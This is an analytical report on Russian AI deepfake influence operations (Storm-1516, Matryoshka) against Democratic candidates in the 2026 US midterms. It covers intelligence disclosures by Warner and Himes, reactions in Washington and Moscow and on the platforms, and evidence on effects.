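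Storm-1516's approach looks more dangerous than Matryoshka's on this evidence. If one influencer's post reached even 100,000 real people, it had more influence than a hundred clips that only bots watched. A newsroom or platform with limited staff would do better to monitor the few large accounts that keep repeating Storm-1516's stories than to track every Matryoshka clip.

The contrast weakened at the end of October. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) describes later fakes about Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine. Their makers dubbed synthetic voices over real local television news broadcasts. Exploiting a news outlet's credibility is Matryoshka's usual method, but the choice of a local station still suggests some tailoring, since many viewers trust their local news more than CNN.

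### Talarico's response and the fakes about Jon Ossoff

Talarico's campaign did not immediately reply to Lead Stories on 21 October. By the next day, his spokesman, JT Ennis, had sent PolitiFact a statement accusing "the most powerful people in the world" of "slandering him with AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories". The statement did not name Russia or repeat the accusation.

The statement also blamed the videos on people protecting a corrupt political system, which could suggest that Talarico's American opponents were involved. YAC News, whose coverage is hostile to Trump, notes that no published evidence shows contact between Storm-1516 and any Republican organization.

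There is less evidence of Russian fakes about Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, than about Talarico. Matryoshka's September videos attacked Ossoff, but YAC News lists only Talarico, Brown and Jackson as Senate candidates whom Storm-1516 targeted in October. Senator Mark Warner said that Talarico and Ossoff were "being dinged" by AI ads, according to Shalev's *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (2026), but he did not identify a particular video in that remark.

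The word "ads" could also cause confusion, because Americans had made AI attacks on both men. In November 2025, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican running for Ossoff's seat, released a deepfake in which Ossoff seemed to mock farmers and defend a government shutdown, according to CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff*. In Texas, a conservative nonprofit had released several AI-generated ads that distorted Talarico's words and positions, according to Tuquero's (2026) *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*. Those ads were out by June, four months before Storm-1516's videos.

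## What US intelligence concluded and how the public learned of it

On 21 October, the day after the Talarico videos appeared, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes told reporters at the Capitol about an intelligence report on foreign efforts to sway the midterms. They said it showed that Russia was again working against Democrats online. Because the report is classified, the public has had to rely on their descriptions and on what officials told the New York Times a month earlier.

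### The overdue threat report

On 18 March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that US intelligence agencies had identified no foreign threat to the November elections (Zengerle, Chiacu and Landay, 2026, *Top US spy says no foreign threats to November elections*). That may have been true in the narrow sense that the agencies had not yet seen an operation aimed at the midterms. But they had found Russian influence efforts in every recent federal election, so it would have been surprising if Russia had stayed out of this one.

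Congress had little in writing to check Gabbard's statement against. By law, the agencies must give Congress a report on election security vulnerabilities and foreign intelligence threats at least 180 days before a federal election, which for the midterms meant by 7 May. On 2 July the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) complained to William Pulte, by then the acting director, that the report had not arrived. The committee had received only one staff briefing on threats to the 2026 elections.

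The same letter cited a second missed deadline. The agencies had finished a classified assessment of foreign threats to the 2024 election on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, but had not published the redacted version that the law requires. Meanwhile, the press was reporting that the White House wanted to declassify intelligence about the 2020 election, which the Democrats called an attempt to validate debunked conspiracy theories. The White House did release documents on election security that summer, but Matishak (2026) reported in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that they revealed nothing new about weaknesses in voting systems.

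Jay Clayton took over from Pulte in late July. Himes welcomed the change and called Clayton "a serious person with integrity", but criticised some of his recent actions (Jim Himes's office, 2026). The threat report reached Congress by 23 September, more than four months late. In the week of 14 September, days after the first celebrity videos appeared, officials from the National Security Agency, the FBI, ODNI and CISA also briefed members of the House committee and staff of its Senate counterpart.

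Himes would not discuss that briefing's contents. He said he had secured a promise of real-time updates until Election Day and would keep pushing for a public, unclassified analysis. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats said he and Warner also wrote to Clayton to urge openness with the public.

The officials told Congress that they would write two more classified reports before the election but would not release any more declassified information or warnings, Matishak reported. In 2024, the agencies had sometimes issued public statements more than once a week.

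### The September assessments

On 18 September the New York Times reported that US intelligence had concluded, in classified assessments completed "in recent months", that the Kremlin had authorised a new digital influence campaign. According to NV's summary, the campaign was meant to spread content on social media and amplify divisions among Americans. The Kremlin's authorisation is the most important public claim about who was ultimately responsible, because outside researchers could not establish it from posts and accounts.

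NV's summary is also rather vague. It refers only to "the Kremlin", which could mean Vladimir Putin or officials who work for him, whereas the agencies said that Putin himself authorised Russia's 2020 operations. It doesn't give the agencies' level of confidence or the kind of evidence they had.

The Times published its article about a week after the first celebrity videos appeared, so intelligence assessments from "recent months" must have rested at least partly on earlier evidence. The agencies may have learned of a decision in Moscow before anyone had made a video of Sarah Jessica Parker. The clips fit such a campaign, but the Times report attributes their link to Matryoshka to Graphika, not to the intelligence agencies.

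US officials also told the Times that the campaign looked less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones, apparently without saying which. Foreign governments have generally made less effort in midterms than in presidential elections, so a smaller campaign would not be unusual. The officials made this judgement before Storm-1516 attacked Talarico and before Bloomberg counted fakes about Democrats in dozens of races. The campaign may have grown since then, or it may have stayed fairly uncoordinated, since one network can produce many videos without much planning.

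### The report that reached Congress in October

A new classified report, probably one of the two that officials had promised in September, reached Congress in the week of 19 October. Accounts differ slightly on how Warner and Himes learned of its findings. Landay (2026) reports in *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (Reuters) that the two men were describing an election security briefing they had requested from Clayton. Meduza, summarising Politico, refers to a written report they had received earlier in the week. They may well have received a document and a briefing about it.

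Warner and Himes gave reporters mostly general information. They said Russia was waging the same kind of online misinformation campaign that the agencies had tracked in 2016, 2020 and 2024, which Himes called "the same old, same old". Its themes included chaos and distrust of institutions and voting machines. Matishak (2026) reports in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that Warner and Himes also suggested Russia was using American support for Ukraine as a wedge issue, as it had in 2022. Meduza adds that, according to the report, Moscow was using AI tools to spread disinformation and undermine trust in individual candidates and the elections as a whole.

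Warner and Himes were comparing the campaign's methods and targets with those of earlier years, and neither gave a figure for its size. The phrase "the same kind" of campaign is therefore consistent with officials' description of it in September as less extensive.

They declined to describe the false stories because that material was classified. Matishak writes that both also "hedged" on how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been. The September claim that the Kremlin authorised the campaign comes from a newspaper's account of secret assessments, and on 21 October two named people who had access to the latest intelligence did not clearly repeat it. They may have been protecting classified details, or the new report may have been less definite on the point.

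The only specific fakes in the published accounts of the roundtable were AI ads against James Talarico and Jon Ossoff. Warner mentioned them, but he was referring to news reports, according to Landay. Several headlines and summaries combined these examples with the classified findings, which gives the impression that intelligence agencies had identified the ads as Russian, though Warner's remark does not show that.

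### Democrats, or anyone who supports Ukraine

Reporters came away with different descriptions of whom Russia opposed:

| Account | Russia's targets |
|---|---|
| Landay (Reuters) | Democrats running in the midterms |
| Matishak (The Record) | The Democratic Party and voters' confidence in the election |
| NPR | Candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine |
| Meduza, summarising Politico | Individual candidates and trust in the elections, with supporters of Ukraine in both parties as possible targets |
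| DiMolfetta (Nextgov/FCW) | Democrats and supporters of Ukraine |

Reuters relies on Warner's remark that Russia "is going after Democrats", which he introduced with "I would argue", so it was partly his own reading. According to NPR, however, the classified report itself showed that Russia opposed Ukraine's supporters in either party. Meduza reports only the lawmakers' prediction that Russia could target Republicans who support Ukraine.

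These accounts are consistent if NPR describes Russia's motive and Reuters describes the result. A campaign against Ukraine's supporters would mostly affect Democrats, as it did in 2022.

The public evidence about targets is more one-sided than NPR's wording might suggest. All the Senate candidates researchers named as victims of Matryoshka and Storm-1516 were Democrats, and no account of the roundtable identifies a Republican whom Russia attacked in 2026 for supporting Ukraine. The report could contain such a case, but the either-party finding probably explains Russia's preferences better than it describes whom the fake videos attacked.

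The difference mattered politically. Most headlines were about Russia attacking Democrats, which made it easier for Republican voters to dismiss the finding as a complaint from the other side. Describing the targets as supporters of Ukraine would have given some Republicans a reason to worry too.

### Voting systems

The October report repeated a long-standing judgement that no country appeared to have the ability or the intention to tamper with the vote. The July letter to Pulte had already said that numerous briefers knew of no credible information about foreign intent or capability to damage the integrity of election infrastructure.

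Some versions of the finding are broader than others. Landay paraphrases Himes as saying there was no evidence that any country could penetrate US election systems and change results. Meduza writes that the agencies had found no proven Russian attempts to hack the election system or campaign networks. In September, however, congressional sources told Matishak that foreign powers were still probing election systems, though there was no evidence of attempts to tamper. Probing can be as simple as scanning a website for weaknesses, as Chinese state hackers did in 2022 to more than 100 web domains belonging to US political parties.

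These statements describe only what the agencies had seen, so they can't rule out an undetected intrusion. But an attack large enough to change a federal result would have had to get past thousands of separate local election offices, many of which keep paper records.

### China, Iran and North Korea

Matishak's account of China's role is stronger than the Reuters version. Matishak writes that the new assessment found China engaging in targeted influence efforts. In the Reuters version, Himes said only that there was "no reason to believe" China had not been making "extremely targeted" efforts, as it had before. That sounds more like an assumption that China had continued its earlier efforts than a report of something new. Without the text of the assessment, it isn't possible to tell which version is closer to the agencies' finding.

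Neither account identifies what the efforts targeted. The likely targets were candidates in specific races, since the classified assessment of the 2024 election found that Beijing had used its influence operations against such candidates. The Chinese Embassy in Washington called Himes's comment "a false allegation and serious smear", according to a later version of the Reuters story carried by Dunya News, *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (2026).

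Matishak also lists Iran and North Korea among the countries running influence efforts but gives no details about either. In September, officials and researchers had told the Times that Chinese activity was less visible than Russia's or Iran's. Officials had also told Congress that AI tools were drawing in smaller players, including Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militia. The available accounts describe Russia's campaign in much more detail than any of the others, perhaps because it was larger or just because reporters asked more about it.

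### Whether the report names the celebrity videos

Two days after the roundtable, a Meduza headline about deepfake celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats said, "U.S. intelligence says Russia is behind it." The article itself does not support that. According to the article, the classified report found that Russia was using AI tools to spread disinformation, but it was Antibot4Navalny that traced the celebrity videos to Matryoshka.

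Neither the other news accounts nor Meduza's summary of Politico shows that the intelligence report names the celebrity videos or Matryoshka. NPR mentions AI-manipulated videos of celebrities in its opening sentence and attributes its overall picture to researchers and briefed lawmakers, but it does not list the videos among the report's findings. The Reuters story and Matishak's article do not mention the celebrities at all. These sources establish only that US intelligence found a wider Russian campaign that used AI.

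The report may still discuss the clips. By the week of 19 October they were more than five weeks old and had been in the national news, so the agencies had plenty of time to examine them. The report is much less likely to cover the Talarico videos, which appeared on the Tuesday of the week Congress received it.

Someone who may not reveal classified examples has to use public ones, even if the two are the same, so Warner's use of press reports also does not show that the agencies had nothing on particular fakes. He and Himes had cited "public reporting" in a 19 October letter to 25 technology companies for the claim that Russia was spreading disinformation on their platforms (House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 2026).

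It is reasonable to infer that the celebrity videos belonged to the campaign the agencies described. Researchers had good evidence that Matryoshka made them, the network has followed the Kremlin's line for years, and the agencies found that Russia was running this kind of campaign at the time. But nobody has publicly confirmed that the agencies' secret report covers these videos. Researchers attributed a fake 2026 video of Christopher Lloyd to Russia, for example, but the October disclosure added no official finding about it. In October 2024, by contrast, the agencies named particular videos and said that Russians had made them.

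### How far to trust a disclosure by two Democrats

Warner and Himes had an obvious interest in the story, because 13 days before an election they were describing a secret report in which their own party was the victim of a foreign power. They also chose which findings to mention, and nobody outside the government could check whether they had left out less helpful ones.

Still, there are good reasons to think the core of their account is accurate. They were speaking under their own names about a document that other members of Congress could read, so inventing a finding would have been risky. Their account matches the agencies' published conclusions about 2020 and 2022 and what officials had told the Times in September. It also includes points that a purely partisan account would probably have left out, such as Russia's opposition to Republicans who support Ukraine. The description of the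 campaign as "the same old, same old" also suggests that they weren't trying to alarm voters.

The two men also had a reason to stress the finding about voting systems. They feared Trump might cite foreign hacking to contest a defeat, and a public statement that the agencies had seen none would make that harder. But this part of their account is the easiest to corroborate, because the agencies had published the same conclusion about earlier elections.

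The disclosure's main weakness is its lack of detail. "Going after Democrats" could describe a large campaign or a few dozen ignored clips, and the disclosure does not indicate which. It also omits the confidence level that intelligence agencies normally attach to their judgements. A high-confidence finding based on intercepted messages would deserve more weight than a moderate-confidence one based on the same posts that Graphika had read.

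A bipartisan statement would have been more persuasive. Himes had issued one in August 2024 with Mike Turner, the Republican who then chaired the House Intelligence Committee. The *Turner and Himes Statement on Foreign Election Influence Efforts* (2024) warned that adversaries were again trying to influence the election and cited Iranian cyberattacks on both presidential campaigns. Turner had an easier decision than his successor, Rick Crawford, would have had in 2026, because the agencies had already publicly blamed Iran and both parties had been victims.

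The administration could have settled most of these doubts by publishing a short summary. Revealing how the agencies learned of a decision in Moscow could make them lose the source, and the Democrats' own letter in July had accepted that officials must weigh this risk before declassifying anything. But a summary can leave out the source, as the brief statements of 2024 did.

Officials may also have had personal reasons for caution. On 23 October, Himes condemned criminal charges against two career intelligence officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, and what he called an apparent investigation by the FBI into its own disbanded Foreign Influence Task Force. He said the charges would make intelligence staff fear political retribution for working on sensitive issues, according to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats. Himes opposes the charges, but an analyst who read about them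 might well have hesitated to press for a public warning about Russia.

### The House briefing and the missing public version

Landay reported that neither the White House nor ODNI immediately replied when reporters asked about the disclosure on 21 October. Himes said Crawford had arranged another House committee briefing on election security for the following week, and Warner said he would push for a similar session in the Senate.

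The House briefing took place as planned. In a statement on 27 October, Himes said it was bipartisan, classified and the committee's fifth before the 2026 election. He said senior intelligence officials had again told members nothing that contradicted the view that no adversary had tried to interfere with election infrastructure or vote counting. He urged Americans to stay on "high alert" for disinformation, particularly given advances in AI.

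He did not mention Russia, the Democrats or any video, so the statement neither strengthens nor weakens what he and Warner had said six days earlier. It shows that Republicans on the committee heard directly from the agencies before the vote and could judge whether the two Democrats had described the intelligence fairly. Their silence would be weak evidence either way, because the same secrecy rules apply to them.

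The public may learn more from an assessment of foreign threats that the agencies must publish within 60 days of the end of a federal election cycle, according to the July letter. If the cycle ended on Election Day, the midterm assessment is due at the start of January 2027, but recent practice suggests a longer wait. The public version of the 2022 assessment took thirteen months. The 2024 assessment, which found that Moscow had tried to help Trump, was still unpublished in late September 2026, twenty months after the agencies finished it.

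## Reactions in Washington, in Moscow and on the platforms

In the first news reports after Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes spoke on 21 October, nobody in the Trump administration confirmed or disputed their account of the Russian campaign. Officials' statements to reporters that week were about voter fraud and lawmakers' access to intelligence chiefs, and did not mention Russia.

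### The White House

The White House did not answer Reuters in time for its first story, but spokeswoman Lauren Bis sent NPR a statement saying Trump had "done more than any other President" for free and fair elections (*Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing*, 2026). She accused "extreme Democrats and the media" of dismissing concerns about voter fraud, and said the administration was prosecuting election crimes and making election infrastructure more secure. NPR's story was mainly about whether Trump would reject a defeat, so Bis may only have been answering the reporter's question.

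Earlier in October, a reporter had asked Trump whether he would accept the results. "Of course I will, but we don't want cheating," he replied. That answer left him free to reject a result he considered dishonest.

None of the reports on the roundtable quotes Trump on the Russian campaign. For his views on foreign interference, CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026) relies on a prime-time address in July, in which he cited declassified intelligence that China had acquired American voter data. The intelligence did not show that China had altered any votes or results. It is unclear how much of the data was already public, though the White House says some of it was not.

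That month Trump also said that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea threatened the American election system, and he promised to declassify intelligence about its weaknesses, according to *Песков ответил на обвинение Трампа во вмешательстве в американские выборы* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. He made this public accusation two months before the celebrity videos appeared, and it concerned the voting system rather than online propaganda. The intelligence agencies saw a Russian propaganda campaign online but no foreign plan to interfere with the voting system.

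In the weeks before the disclosure, Trump had eased economic sanctions on Russia and put more pressure on Ukraine to end its fight against Russian forces, Landay wrote for Reuters. On 5 September, Vladimir Putin received Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff and son-in-law Jared Kushner at the Kremlin, according to a photo caption in The Jerusalem Post's *Lawmakers say Russia is targeting Democrats with misinformation*. Neither article connects these events with the administration's response to the campaign.

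### Republicans in Congress

Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, arranged the election security briefing that members received the following week, according to Matishak, who does not quote him. The Reuters, NPR and CBS News reports do not quote Crawford or any other Republican on the two intelligence committees about Russia. The reporters were covering an event held by two Democrats, and their articles don't mention asking Republicans for comment, so the lack of quotes doesn't show that Republicans refused.

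Some Republicans had shown concern before the videos appeared. In July, they signed a letter led by Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, that urged the administration to assess whether Russia might use its latest European tactics against the midterms. The signatories cited deepfakes, cyberattacks and coordinated disinformation in Moldova and Armenia, according to her office's *Ross Leads Lawmakers in Calling for Federal Review*. Signing a warning about what Russia might do was easier for Republicans than endorsing a finding, two weeks before the vote, that Russia was attacking their opponents.

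When a reporter asked Warner whether Republican lawmakers would speak out if Trump challenged the result, he answered that hope springs eternal.

### Planning for a disputed result

At the roundtable, Warner and Himes also said they feared President Trump might claim that foreign hackers had tampered with the vote and use the claim to contest a Republican defeat. Himes told NPR that it would be irresponsible not to assume this, "speaking as somebody who was in the chamber on January 6, 2021". Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol that day while Congress was certifying his defeat.

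A false claim of foreign hacking would be harder to rebut than an ordinary claim of fraud. Local officials can answer a fraud claim by recounting ballots or checking a voter's registration in public, but a president who alleges foreign hacking can say that the proof is secret, or declassify only the parts that help his case. CBS News reports that Warner and Himes worried about both fabricated and selectively presented intelligence.

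They said they had "war-gamed" several scenarios. In one, Trump used a single piece of intelligence to cast doubt on the result. In another, he cited alleged foreign interference as an excuse to seize ballot boxes or voting equipment. Matishak adds that someone could also block the new Congress from taking its seats in January.

The fear of seizures had a recent basis. In January 2026 the FBI searched the election hub in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, took part. Warner and Himes wrote to her about it on 29 January, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). The FBI had a search warrant, which requires a judge's approval, so the search differed from a president ordering agents to take ballots during a count. But an intelligence chief joining a search of a local election office was unusual, and the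 search showed that federal agents might enter one.

On 16 July, Himes, Carson and Castro (2026) and other House Democrats had also written to the heads of several agencies, including CIA Director John Ratcliffe. They warned against a "reckless effort to weaponize intelligence" in support of false claims about election security. They said such an effort would do lasting damage to public trust and the agencies' relationship with Congress.

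Warner and Himes asked Ratcliffe and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to be reachable by phone on Election Day. If Trump or his officials alleged foreign interference, Warner wanted to ask immediately what the intelligence was based on and where it came from.

As an example, Himes said that if Trump announced at noon that Iran had attacked the election, Himes would go on television and explain that he belonged to the Gang of Eight, the senior members of Congress who receive the most sensitive briefings. He would then say that he had not been told of any such operation and had no reason to believe the claim. Himes called this "the first step" and acknowledged that it would not end the crisis.

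The lack of a briefing would not have proved that there was no attack, and Trump could have replied that the intelligence had arrived that morning. A phone call to Clayton or Ratcliffe could have settled whether the agencies had such intelligence, but only if they were willing to contradict the president who had appointed them.

Their offices promised less than that. An ODNI spokesperson told CBS News that Clayton had made clear to the committees' leaders that he was "available to them 24/7 on any issue". The CIA said Ratcliffe was responsive to its oversight committees and would remain available "as appropriate", which lets him decide when a call is appropriate. Neither office said what its director would do if Trump made a claim the agencies could not support.

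Himes had more confidence in career analysts, who he thought would resist pressure to invent evidence. He was less sure that the agencies could still detect a real attack after losing so many technical experts. If they missed one, his televised denial would be mistaken.

The two men also complained that ODNI had not delivered the election threat reports that the law requires 120, 60 and 30 days before the vote. The reports would have given Congress a written record to compare with any sudden claim on Election Day. Warner said that Gabbard and William Pulte, who ran the office before Clayton, had "zero interest in complying with the law", and gave Clayton credit for trying to fix some of the problems. The first deadline, 6 July, passed before Clayton took over, but he was in charge when the other two passed, on 4 September and 4 October.

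Warner said that more than 75 groups outside the two committees were also preparing, and that they were meeting regularly and were "fully lawyered up". He and Himes had urged business leaders and former military and intelligence officials to speak up if something went wrong.

By publicly predicting that the president would lie about the result, senior lawmakers gave voters who heard them one more reason to distrust the election, as Russian propagandists wanted them to. But the warning also gave reporters and officials time to decide what evidence they would demand. Asking for that evidence calmly would have been harder after the president had already made an accusation.

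### Moscow and Beijing

The Russian embassy did not immediately reply to Reuters on 21 October. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov had already issued a general denial in response to Trump's July accusation. He told reporters that Russia had not influenced American elections in any way and that the Kremlin "resolutely" rejected any such charge, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported on 17 July. *Russia Rejects Accusations of Interference in Electoral Processes in US* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, adds that Russia expects others to stay out of its internal affairs.

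Peskov claimed that American investigations had cleared Russia of influencing the campaign. That is false, since US intelligence agencies found that Russia had tried to influence the 2020 election in Trump's favour. Peskov also complained that Trump was relying on anonymous, unproven information from the intelligence services. This objection is more reasonable, because the agencies rarely publish their evidence, but it does not apply to the findings of independent researchers, who traced Matryoshka's videos from public posts.

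The Kremlin does not seem to have commented on the celebrity videos. On 2 November, the day before the vote, Peskov called the midterms an internal American matter that Moscow was watching closely, "like the whole world". He added that Trump would stay in office and keep conducting his own foreign policy whatever the result, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков назвал промежуточные выборы в США внутренним делом Америки* (2026).

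Peskov repeated this position on 4 November, after the Republicans had lost both chambers. "We sincerely hope that he will continue his peacemaking efforts," he said of Trump, adding that another round of three-way talks on Ukraine would take place soon. When reporters asked whether a Democratic Congress would get in Trump's way, he again called it an internal matter, according to Meduza's *‘We sincerely hope Trump will continue his peacemaking efforts,’ Kremlin says* (2026). These remarks suggest that Moscow cared a good deal about Trump's diplomacy, but they are not evidence for or against a covert campaign, because a government that had run one would also have called the election an internal matter.

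China's embassy responded more directly, calling Himes's comment about Chinese influence efforts a false allegation and a smear, though its reply came too late for the first version of Reuters' story. Himes had said that recent intelligence assessments showed influence efforts by China, Russia and Iran, according to CBS News.

### X, Bluesky and Meta

Graphika found in September that X had suspended the accounts that posted Matryoshka's attacks on Democratic candidates, but the campaign was still producing new videos in October. X's notice on a suspended account doesn't identify who ran it.

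Bluesky's response is less clear. Internetua's *Кремль активізує кампанії дезінформації перед виборами у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the New York Times report of 18 September, says the videos about Senate candidates appeared on X and Bluesky but mentions no action by either company.

The same article describes Meta's more open response to a different campaign. In August, Meta reported a network of Iran-linked accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the content was AI-generated and opposed Republicans. By naming a country, Meta gave voters information they could not get from a suspension notice.

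Two days before the roundtable, Warner and Himes sent 25 technology companies a letter about Russian disinformation. News reports on the roundtable mention no replies to the letter.

Outsiders also find it increasingly hard to judge how well platforms are responding. On 14 October, DiResta (2026) warned in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that researchers' shrinking access to platform data made it harder to check claims about Russian bots, such as the rumour that the strikes on Yandex had silenced them. Without data on the rest of the network, nobody outside X can tell whether its suspensions removed most of Matryoshka's accounts or only those that researchers had pointed out.

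Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, writes that X's owner, Elon Musk, gave $158 million to a Senate Republican fund, which the next day passed it to a group attacking James Talarico. Shalev's newsletter is openly hostile to Musk, and the donation does not show that he affected how X treated the Russian videos. X did remove the original posts accusing Talarico, but took more than a day to do so.

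### The people and news outlets in the fakes

Jamie Lee Curtis's publicist denied the fake video about her in September. Other stars' responses are mostly missing from the coverage. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans* (2026), for instance, names Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher but quotes none of them.

The celebrities may have had a good reason to keep quiet, since the clips of them had drawn little attention and a denial from Roberts or Cher would have made headlines. But the accusation against Talarico had already spread widely while Texans were voting, and his campaign publicly condemned the deepfakes. San Antonio police had no report of the alleged assault, according to Shalev.

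Some of the news organisations that Matryoshka imitated responded by investigating it. The New York Times, whose name the operators had put on the Curtis video, reported on the campaign within a week of the first clips. Bloomberg, which the network had impersonated in Europe, exposed the inflated view counts. The CNN logo appeared on all 16 of the first celebrity videos, but neither Meduza nor Internetua quotes a response from CNN.

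No real lawsuit over the videos appears in the coverage, though Matryoshka's operators invented one for their fake CNN report in September. Suing or prosecuting the people who run the network would be hard because nobody has publicly identified them. The FBI task force that once investigated such campaigns no longer exists.

The October reports by Landay, Matishak, NPR and CBS News mention no sanctions or indictments over the videos. October was early by the standard of 2024, when the Treasury did not impose sanctions over deepfakes of the candidates until December, after the election.

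## Late October to December: the vote and the evidence of effect

Researchers who track Storm-1516 and similar groups told NPR in late October that they expected fakes about voting and ballot processing around Election Day. The best-documented Russian fakes of the last ten days instead accused Democratic Senate candidates of assault or violence, as the Talarico videos had. The false ballot stories that fact-checkers examined during that period had no clear link to Russia.

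### Two fake local newscasts

On 26 October, an account on X posted a one-minute clip in which Cleveland's Channel 19 seemed to report that four former staffers had accused Sherrod Brown of sexual assault. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it to a real report, broadcast on 21 October, about an attack ad in the race for Ohio governor. The forgers kept the newsreader's opening words, "Also breaking now", then switched to a synthetic voice. They left the original time and temperature in the corner of the screen.

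A detection tool rated the clip 88.4% likely to contain AI-generated speech, but the original broadcast, posted on the station's YouTube channel, is much better evidence.

The clip first appeared just before 3 pm Ohio time. By about 6:15 pm, judging by the identification number of its post on X, the Gnida Project had publicly attributed the clip to Storm-1516. Another account posted the clip more than four hours later, so the quick attribution evidently did not stop people from sharing it. X later suspended the first account. NewsGuard also attributed the clip to Storm-1516 the next day, based on its format and how it spread.

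A similar fake about Troy Jackson, the Democratic candidate in Maine, appeared on 28 October. It imitated the local station WABI and claimed that he had threatened to cut disobedient staff in half with his logging axe. Jackson has worked as a logger, and the forgers based the story on that fact, as they had with Talarico's teaching job.

WABI's general manager told Lead Stories that the station had not produced or aired the video and had asked X to remove it. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that the detection tool rated the speech 99.1% likely to be AI-generated, but the pictures only 12.3%. Such scores would be expected if the clip combined a synthetic voice with real footage.

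The evidence of a Russian origin is weaker for this clip. YAC News attributes it to Storm-1516, but Lead Stories names no source. Its close resemblance to the Brown clip supports the attribution, but a copycat could have imitated that clip, which was available two days earlier.

The public attributions of these fakes came from private researchers. CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the Brown and Talarico videos, according to MPR News. This was consistent with officials' September decision to issue no more declassified warnings before the vote. As late as Election Day in 2024, CISA and two other agencies were naming Russia as the source of fake videos of fraud, Votebeat reported.

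Television stations could tell voters that the newscasts were fake without the government's help, because they knew what they had broadcast. WABI did so within a day. Officials could have helped more with the origin of the clips, especially the Jackson one, because they may have had evidence that outside researchers lacked.

### False stories about ballots

One story that spread before the vote claimed that dozens of Pennsylvania election workers had received orders to destroy Trump ballots. It blamed Tom Wolf and Kathy Boockvar, who were the state's governor and chief election official in 2020. Lead Stories traced the story to a Facebook page that lists its category as "comedian", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). People then copied it to other platforms without the comedy label. This hid the story's source, much as laundering hides the source of a Russian fake, though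 perhaps nobody intended this.

Another fake showed a post in which Trump seemed to declare victory in the midterms and call counting ballots a waste of time. Lead Stories did not find the post on his Truth Social account or in an archive of his posts.

On Election Day, equipment problems in New York and Florida prompted unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. A bomb threat also forced an Ohio polling place to move voting outdoors briefly (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). In 2024, the FBI said that many of that year's bomb threats appeared to come from Russian email domains. A Russian email address does not prove that the sender was Russian, and the single threat in Ohio is not evidence of foreign involvement.

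These episodes help explain why a Russian effect is so hard to isolate. Americans can turn a broken machine into a story about fraud within hours, without foreign help. A voter who lost confidence in the count that day could have heard such claims from a neighbour, a politician, a comedian or a Russian operative.

### The result

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They needed a net gain of four seats to take the Senate, where Republicans had held 53 of the 100 seats. Six of the nine Senate candidates whom Matryoshka attacked in September were running for Republican-held seats, so several of the operation's targets very probably won. The campaign failed if Russia aimed to keep Congress under Republican control.

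But that doesn't show the campaign had no effect. A false accusation can reduce a winning candidate's margin, and nobody can rerun the election without it to measure the difference. More than eight million Texans voted in each of the 2018 and 2022 midterms. A fake that kept 10,000 Talarico supporters at home would have reduced his margin by about an eighth of a percentage point, far too little for a poll to detect.

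Comparing races that the Russians targeted with races they ignored would not solve the problem. The operators concentrated on important contests, which also attracted more money, advertising and news coverage. Bloomberg found attacks in most of the year's races for governor and the Senate, so few races are left for comparison, and those were probably less competitive.

The campaign may have had aims besides winning seats, such as weakening support for Ukraine or trust in elections. A Democratic victory does not rule out some success at those.

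### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

The best study of a Russian campaign's effect on American voters concerns the Internet Research Agency's posts in 2016. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues (2023) surveyed almost 1,500 Americans more than once during the election year and, with their permission, collected posts from the accounts they followed. This allowed the researchers to compare people with different levels of exposure and see whether their views had changed.

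One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts. People who called themselves strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents were. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

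Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian tweets and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. This is good evidence that the tweets did not swing large numbers of voters. Most of the people exposed were already likely to vote for Trump, and other political posts greatly outnumbered the Russian ones.

The study has limits that matter for 2026. Eady and colleagues measured which posts could have appeared in a person's feed, because they couldn't see what anyone read. They did not study Facebook or the Russian theft and release of Democratic emails. Their method might also miss a strong effect on a very small number of people.

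X also now fills much of a user's feed with recommended posts from accounts they don't follow, so a list of followed accounts would be a poorer guide to what they see. Most posts in 2016 were ordinary political messages, whereas the Talarico videos accused a candidate of a serious crime two weeks before the vote. The study is evidence against a large effect in 2026, but it can't rule out an effect from one such video.

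### Whether deepfakes deceive and persuade

Experiments can test the effect of a single video directly, because the researchers decide who sees it. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, created fake scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren. They hired an actor to perform the scenes and swapped in Warren's face, a technique Storm-1516 often uses. Some participants watched a video, and others got the same false scandal as text or audio.

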